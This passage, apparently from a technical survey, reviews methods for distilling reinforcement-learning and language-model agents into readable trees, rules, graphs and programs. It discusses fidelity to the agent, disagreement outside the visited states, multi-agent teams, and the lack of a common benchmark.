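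They tested the method mainly on a simulated search-and-rescue task, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. The agents followed hand-written strategies, so the researchers knew the true reason for each action. One strategy was to rescue victims as soon as possible, another to explore every room first, and a third to follow a fixed route and ignore everything else. For comparison, they also tested the language model with examples of the agent's behaviour instead of the path, and with neither. The table shows how often GPT-4's explanations identified the correct strategy. In the first two rows, the agent's current action fits both rescuing and exploring.

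| Agent's strategy | With tree path | With examples | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue first | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explore first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, the language model tended to treat rescuing people as a rescue agent's goal. This was right when the agent was rescuing people and almost always wrong otherwise. Providing the path corrected the error because it showed which features the tree had tested. For example, an explorer's path includes a test for unexplored rooms but none for rubble.

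The fixed route also revealed a problem with using predictions to measure understanding. The language model predicted the agent's next action correctly 65% of the time when given examples of behaviour, and 40% of the time when given the path. From the examples, it detected that the agent moved north and south, but it never identified the reason. People could also predict the agent's actions correctly without understanding the reason for them.

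A path is also of limited use for predicting future actions. When the rescuing agent was about to reach its current goal, the language model predicted the next action correctly only 40% of the time, because the path contained little about what came after that goal.

### Counting false statements

Zhang and colleagues also checked GPT-4's explanations by hand for hallucinations (false information presented as fact). Explanations based on the path contained far fewer than the others. Those based on examples sometimes contained more than those based on neither the path nor examples, apparently because the language model was more cautious when it had no information about the agent. The number of hallucinations was unrelated to how well the language model predicted the next action.

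The researchers then tested 29 people, mostly university students. Participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They also marked anything in the explanation that seemed false or illogical. Participants predicted significantly better with explanations based on the path than with no explanation, explanations based on examples, or the path's tests written out in a fixed format. The estimated odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high, but the paper's main text and appendix assign these figures to different comparisons.

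Participants did not make significantly better predictions with a human expert's explanations than with explanations based on the path. This doesn't show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good, because participants' results differed between them in only 16 cases.

Participants liked explanations based on examples about as much as those based on the path, even though their predictions were worse with the examples. Ratings alone would not have shown this difference. In interviews, some participants said they knew an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could have been true of another agent.

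Participants also showed no significant ability to spot false statements. The estimated odds of marking an explanation as false were 1.6 times as high when it contained a false statement, but the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 0.25 to 10. That range is too wide to establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that people can't reliably detect false statements, though the study gives good reason not to rely on readers to catch errors.

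### Turning text back into rules

Researchers can catch some false explanations without a user study. Someone who reads "I go left when the battery is low" will expect the agent to go left whenever the battery is low. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) turns such sentences into rules and tests whether the agent follows them.

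Their method first replaces each number in the agent's recorded states with a level such as "low" or "high". For each action, it groups similar states, drops the rarest ones, and describes each group by the features that have the same level throughout. A fixed template turns these descriptions into sentences. The researchers also tried using three language models to write the sentences, but the models left out information and made mistakes, so they use a language model only to translate the user's question into a database query.

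To test the text, they turn each condition into a rule that votes for its action, weighted by the rule's accuracy. A state that no rule covers gets the action of the nearest condition. They then count all the conditions, those that appear under more than one action, and the states that no condition covers. They also measure how often the rules' action matches the agent's, and the return from following the rules without the agent.

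With two levels per feature, the explanations averaged 15 conditions, about three of which were contradictory because they appeared under more than one action. The rules matched the agent in 75% of recorded states. With six levels, the explanations were longer, averaging 21 conditions, but fewer than one was contradictory on average, and the rules matched the agent in 80% of recorded states.

Rules that agreed with the agent fairly often could still fail at the task. On cart-pole, the two-level rules agreed with the agent in 73% of states but earned only about 17% of the highest return in the comparison. Terra and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in a few critical states. On Mountain Car, rules that agreed in 92% to 94% of states could reach the goal in some episodes.

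The method was also applied to agents that tilt the antennas of mobile-phone base stations. The agents earned a reward of 0.554 per step, out of a possible 1. Rules that agreed with them 70% of the time earned 0.544, while more detailed rules that agreed 80% of the time earned only 0.505.

This procedure can detect text that misdescribes the agent, but it doesn't test whether anyone understands the text. A program applying the rules can add up weighted votes from 21 conditions and find the nearest match for a state the rules don't cover, but a person reading the same sentences would probably remember the first few conditions and guess the rest.

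## Problems that no family has solved

### Disagreement outside the visited states

Terra and colleagues measured agreement in states from the agent's own recordings, as most work on distillation does. A student can match the agent in every one of these states and still give the wrong reason for its actions. For example, the rule "turn back when the battery is no higher than the distance home" matches the battery robot's policy in all 15 visited states, but not in ten other combinations of cell and battery level, such as cell 2 with 4 units.

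The agent gets the robot home from all ten of these, but the rule does so from only four and strands it in the other six. For example, when the robot is in cell 4 with 5 units, the rule sends it to cell 5, where it is five steps from home with 4 units left.

Measuring agreement on the loop more exactly would not help. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) distils agents into ordered rules and computes the disagreement rate ε exactly instead of estimating it from sample runs. It proves that the student loses at most

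2Rε / (1 − γ)²

of the agent's return, where R is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, no return can exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.5%. The larger problem is that ε weights each state by how often the agent visits it. For the wrong rule about the robot, ε is zero. The bound then guarantees, correctly, that the rule loses no return, but the rule is still a wrong explanation.

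This failure is easier to notice in some families than in others. A graph of abstract states often has no node for a situation unlike the recorded ones, so its user at least notices the gap. Trees, programs and rule lists with a default rule give an action for every state, without showing which states the data covered. A recovered reward should help most in new situations, but many rewards fit the same behaviour, so the method may recover the wrong one.

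Some researchers have tested whether the student and the agent agree in altered states. In *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023) trained agents on images of traffic and of Pong, then distilled them into small student networks that received lists of object positions instead of images. They looked for the smallest change to a list that made the student choose a different action, drew the changed scene as an image, and checked whether the agent chose the same new action.

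In a roundabout task, the students of one agent earned 97% to 99% of its return, depending on the training loss, but only 68% of the altered scenes passed the check. For another agent, the students earned 89% to 94% of its return, and 61% of the scenes passed. In a highway task, 97% of the scenes passed for two of the three agents. The test is strict because it uses states just beyond the student's decision boundary, where a small difference between the two models can change the action. Some failures may also have occurred because the search found no suitable change, rather than because the models disagreed.

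### Equally good students that disagree

Two students fitted to the same data can behave differently. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, cloned an optimal taxi policy 100 times, changing only the random starting weights. The taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel, and the data covered every state of the task. Gross and colleagues then calculated every state each network could reach and the probability of every move between those states, so their comparison did not depend on sampling. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

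These 82 networks differed in how sensitive they were to each input. For example, fuel ranked second in some and third in others. The published rankings mostly differ by a place or two, which is weak evidence that the networks had different reasons for their actions. The networks differed more on longer tasks. When Gross and colleagues tested five of them on completing seven jobs, the probabilities of success were 0, 0, 0.18, 0.94 and 1. None of the five could complete nine jobs, although the optimal policy still always succeeded.

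These students were networks, but trees can have the same problem. When two features nearly always rise and fall together, a few examples can determine which one CART tests. In a related result, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that a language model used as a stand-in for a closed one can match its predictions without relying on the same inputs.

Combining students improves performance but makes the explanation longer, because a reader has to understand every student and the vote that combines them. A majority vote of the five taxi networks always completed seven jobs, and *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such combinations for new environments.

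Students can also behave differently from the agent on ordinary runs. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree kept a simulated grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for its agent. The tree therefore often acted in late situations that the agent had not reached. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree balanced a pole for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes. But the tree switched rapidly between fixed forces, which rocked the pole between two angles, while the agent adjusted its force smoothly.

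Researchers can fit several students that match the data equally well, find states where the students disagree, and run the agent there. For the robot, a single query in cell 2 with 4 units would rule out the wrong rule. This method requires access to the agent and a way to put it into chosen states. Some of those states may never occur in practice, and the agent's action there may then be arbitrary. To solve the problem convincingly, researchers would have to report agreement on a stated set of altered states and show that refitted students lead to the same explanation.

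### What an object detector hides

Many agents receive images, and a tree that tests single pixels is unreadable. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, convert each frame into a list of objects before fitting a tree:

1. Treat the most common colour as the background.
2. Join neighbouring pixels of the same colour into one object, or sprite.
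3. Record each sprite's position, and calculate its velocity from the previous frame.

The trees were trained on 25 episodes that began with 0 to 24 idle steps, then tested on five new episodes with 25 to 29. In a second version, the game had a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's choice and repeating the previous action. The table shows how often the tree chose the agent's action in seven of the 13 games. "Held-out" means parts of the 25 episodes that the tree had not trained on.

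| Game | Held-out | New games | Held-out, random repeats | New games, random repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.0% | 97.4% | 88.7% | 98.5% |
| Breakout | 92.3% | 98.2% | 85.6% | 96.3% |
| Seaquest | 93.2% | 99.0% | 66.2% | 72.6% |
| Pong | 90.3% | 90.0% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Space Invaders | 78.9% | 99.5% | 78.0% | 65.3% |
| Demon Attack | 87.7% | 67.8% | 79.6% | 64.6% |
| Boxing | 74.1% | 58.0% | 77.6% | 76.2% |

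Without random repeats, Atari games are deterministic, so a few more idle steps at the start may lead to much the same game. The high figures for new games of this kind are therefore weaker evidence of agreement in unfamiliar situations than they seem. The lower figures for Seaquest with random repeats are probably a better guide.

Sieusahai and Guzdial prove that their grouping loses no part of the image, because every pixel belongs either to a sprite or to the background. But a sprite may not be something a person would call an object. In Breakout, the ball and the paddle have the same colour, so they become a single new sprite when they touch. In Boxing, each position of a moving arm creates another sprite. The list also has no features for the distance between two objects, which probably matters in Boxing. The trees may also be hard to read, because Sieusahai and Guzdial used standard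 software settings, which put no limit on depth. They show only the top three levels of the Breakout tree.

A detector can also hide the real reason for an agent's action. Suppose the battery robot sees its corridor through a camera, and a warning light comes on when the battery reaches 5 units. The network might respond to the light, but a tree that receives only the cell number and the battery level would test the battery level instead. The tree's predictions would match the network's actions until the warning light failed.

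Sieusahai and Guzdial tested whether the agents used the same sprites as the students, which in this test were ensembles of 100 trees instead of single trees. They changed the sprites that mattered most to the student and then ran the agent. The agent's action changed in 72% of cases on average, ranging from 41% in the game Asterix to 95% in Ms. Pac-Man. This is some evidence that the sprites matter to the agent. However, they counted any change of action, whether or not the student predicted it, and did not compare the results with the effect of changing unimportant sprites.

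Newer methods have not removed the problem. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) uses readable rules to choose between lower-level skills, but the rules need a list of objects as input. *Behavior Graphs* (2026) avoids hand-made features by grouping moments of a robot's behaviour according to the output of the policy's own image encoder. These groups reflect distinctions the policy's network makes, but a person must look at examples to describe them in words.

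Trees, rules and programs suffer most from this problem because their conditions have to name something. A method would have to pass two tests to solve it. Moving an object in the image should change the agent's action as the student predicts, and changing the image without changing the object list should leave the action the same. Samadi and colleagues ran the first test but not the second.

### Memory

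The current observation alone does not determine the action of an agent with memory. Moore machines can represent the missing information, but their states are often hard to interpret. Programs can store this information in named variables if someone knows which variables to provide. A tree or a rule list can use it only as an extra input. For instance, when the Atari games repeated actions at random, Sieusahai and Guzdial added the last action to the tree's inputs.

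Keeping the whole history would avoid the choice but make the student too large. *Behavior Graphs* describes this trade-off for its robots. A graph that merges repeated behaviours has a limited number of nodes, while a tree of complete histories grows with every new order of behaviours.

A summary of the past is sufficient if the agent acts the same way after any two histories that share that summary and the same current observation. For the robot without a battery gauge, the number of steps since the last recharge is sufficient, but the last action is not, because it does not show how many pushes there have been. It is hard to find a sufficient summary for a large network and to show that it still works for unrecorded histories.

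### Several agents

When agents work as a team, the right action for one depends on what the others do. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, extended VIPER to this setting in two ways. Their simpler method, IVIPER, fits one tree at a time and lets the original networks control all the other agents. Each tree therefore learns to work with networks, not with the other trees. MAVIPER trains the trees together:

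1. Run the current trees as a team, and record what the original networks would have done.
2. For each agent, give more weight to states where its own choice matters whatever the others do. The weight is the average, over the others' actions, of the agent's Q-value for its usual action minus its lowest Q-value for any action.
3. Grow all the trees one level at a time. Before each split, predict what every finished tree would do in each recorded state, and discard the states in which too few trees would match their networks.
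4. Repeat from step 1, and keep the best team.

The discarding in step 3 is based on the idea that one correct action is of little use when the rest of the team acts incorrectly.

Milani and colleagues tested trees of depth 6 or less in three simulated tasks. In one, two defenders must cover two targets so that an adversary cannot tell which is the real one. Against a range of opponents, IVIPER's trees of depth 4 succeeded in 33% of episodes, and MAVIPER's success rate was 44 percentage points higher. Judging from the trees, this may be because MAVIPER's defenders each focused mostly on a different target, while IVIPER's both focused on the real one. In a task where three agents had to spread out over three targets, MAVIPER's teams did significantly better than the others at every depth. In a chase between two predators and two prey, its advantage over IVIPER was significant in only two settings.

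Milani and colleagues measured performance instead of similarity because they wanted to use the trees in place of the networks. Step 3 is a drawback for explanation because it removes the situations in which it is hardest for small trees to jointly copy the networks, and these may be where the networks' coordination most needs explaining.

Fidelity is also harder to achieve for a team. If each of three trees matches its network in 90% of states and their errors are independent, all three match in only 73% of states. With ten agents, all ten match in only 35%. Solving this problem would require reporting this joint agreement and showing that people who read the trees can predict what the team will do. The difficulty remains with any kind of student, because readers given separate graphs, programs or rewards would also have to work out how the agents interact.

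### Agents built on language models

A language-model agent reads its instructions and a record of what has happened so far, writes some reasoning, and takes an action such as running a command or searching a database. Its state can be thousands of words long, and its network can have hundreds of billions of parameters. Attempts to distil such agents multiplied in 2026, but few fit a readable student to recorded behaviour and report how often the student agrees with the agent.

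One of the clearest examples is the supervisor for warehouse robots in *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026). It used a language model to decide what a robot should do when it might be stuck, such as wait, plan a new route or call a person. Every two seconds, the model received a report with about 40 fields. When it gave the same answer in more than one episode, that answer became a trusted rule in a decision tree, and the system then used the model only for situations that no trusted rule covered.

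After each episode, Ceder and colleagues reran the simulation without each intervention to check whether it had been needed. They removed a rule after ten unnecessary or harmful interventions if at most one had been needed. The final trees had about 30 rules. On 20 new layouts where the robot's own controller always failed, the trees ended an average of 18.3 episodes correctly without consulting the model, while the model alone averaged 16.3.

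Removing rules makes the tree a better supervisor but a worse explanation of the model. For example, the model's first answer was to wait for every pedestrian in the robot's way. The replays showed that waiting was often unnecessary, so the rule disappeared, even though it described what the model did. Without the replays, the trees kept such rules and ended 194 of the 200 training layouts correctly, compared with 198 with the replays. The task also suited a tree, because the report already consisted of named fields and the thresholds in the rules came from the model's own instructions.

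*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) summarises language-model agents as graphs. It reduces each step to a label, such as the name of the tool used, and merges all histories that end with the same label into one state. On 12 datasets, the resulting machines had 7 to 43 states, and nearly every step in new recordings followed an arrow in the machine. The method always produces one state per label plus a starting state, so the small size is not a finding about the agents. In these data, knowing the previous label removes only 51% to 68% of the uncertainty (entropy) about the next one.

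Cho and colleagues also built one machine from the runs of four language models on customer-service tasks, and it covered every step of all four models' runs. They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape this structure more than the model does. The machine is therefore useful for monitoring, but its arrows alone cannot explain why one model behaves differently from another. *TraceGraph* (2026) also places runs by different models on one graph, to find regions where they tend to fail.

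Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) keep more of the history in *ATLAS*. A language model first sorts an agent's actions and observations into categories. A standard algorithm then merges histories only if what follows them looks similar, so two states can have the same label but different futures. The researchers obtained Markov chains with 57 states for one task and 41 for another, using 20 runs per task of a security-testing agent. They cut each chain to seven states for display.

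The smaller chains show how the agent succeeds but leave out most of its failures and detours. Simplifying them can also hide an important step by merging it with others. When a much smaller language model followed the full chains one step at a time, its success rate rose from 2% to 38%, so the chains contain useful knowledge about the tasks. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the chains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds statistical checks that show when such a chain does not fit the recorded runs.

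Language models write code well, so programs seem a natural choice, but most of this work again aims at a high score. *Program Distillation* (2026) turns a language model's reasoning into programs for 27 control tasks, and the programs scored higher on average than a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model writes one tree to predict a partner's behaviour and another to choose its own action. The model generates these trees from instructions, so they show the behaviour it proposes, which may differ from how it would act directly.

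*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) has a narrower goal and checks the result more directly. It replaces a single language-model call within a larger system with a Python function that reproduces the call's recorded outputs from its inputs. If the function declines to answer, the system calls the model as before. The system keeps the function only if it rarely gives a wrong answer on examples withheld from training. A student that covers only part of an agent's behaviour and declines to answer in other cases may be a more realistic goal than a readable copy of the whole agent.

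Randomness also limits the agreement that any student can reach. Suppose an agent buys a share with a probability of 80% and sells it otherwise. Two independent decisions by this agent agree in 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of cases. A student does best by always choosing to buy, which matches the agent in 80% of cases, and more training cannot raise this figure.

Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Semantic Distillation*, measured how consistently language-model agents make the same decisions in a simulated stock market. They repeated 1,998 recorded decisions about 20 times each. The agents made the recorded choice again 94% of the time when they kept the analysis they had written before, but only 79% when they wrote a new one. A student's rate of agreement with such an agent therefore means little unless we also know how often the agent agrees with itself. The student in this study was another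 neural network, with 13.2 million parameters, so it lets the simulation run with less computation but doesn't explain the agents' decisions.

If a formal model of the task exists, it may be possible to check the language model without a student. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each reachable state to the language model in a prompt, records the action it chooses, and gives the resulting system to a model checker. This works only if the language model's decision depends on the current state alone, which is rarely true of an agent that reads its own history.

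### No common benchmark

Researchers still choose their own agents, tasks and measures, so results from different papers are hard to compare. Verma and colleagues do not report fidelity, and neither do Kohler and colleagues, who compare readability and return. Sieusahai and Guzdial report fidelity, but no test with people and no proof. Readability has no common unit either. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves, while Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked language models to rate ORCAID's rules.

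Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a high score for the student does not show that it has kept the teacher's other abilities. The argument concerns distillation in general, where the student is usually a smaller network. In one of the examples, a test of distilled code models found behavioural differences of up to 62% that ordinary accuracy scores had missed. Wang proposes that every paper include a "Distillation Loss Statement" with eight entries. For the wrong rule about the battery robot, it might look like this:

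| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Explaining when the robot turns back |
| Main measure | Agreement in the 15 visited states: 100% |
| Other abilities that matter | Getting home whenever the charge is sufficient |
| What the student should preserve | The agent's action in every state |
| Stress test | All 75 combinations of cells 1 to 5 and battery levels 1 to 15 |
| Observed losses | Disagreement in 10 of the 75; the robot is stranded from 6 of those 10 |
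| Accepted losses | None |
| Consequences for use | Rely on the rule only for trips that start at the charger |

Wang concedes that many abilities are hard to define or measure, especially if the teacher is a closed system, and that some of a teacher's behaviour is not worth preserving. But a student meant to explain an agent should preserve the agent's faults, because they may be what readers most need to know about. Such statements alone would not make papers comparable, since each researcher could still choose an easy stress test.

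A common benchmark would need agents whose true rules are known. *Pando* (2026) provides a template by training language models to make decisions according to randomly generated decision trees over ten named fields, then testing whether explanation methods recover the fields that matter. The correct rule for each decision is known, although the models may not store it as a tree.

The same could work for reinforcement learning agents. One could train one network on the robot's real rule and another on the rule that compares the battery with the distance home, then give a method recordings of both on their usual loop. Because the recordings are identical, any method that uses only them must return the same explanation for both networks, which will be wrong for at least one. To pass, a method would have to query the networks off that loop or examine their internals. In a full benchmark, people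 would also try to predict each network's actions from the explanation, and there would be a property to prove, such as that the robot always gets home when it has enough charge.
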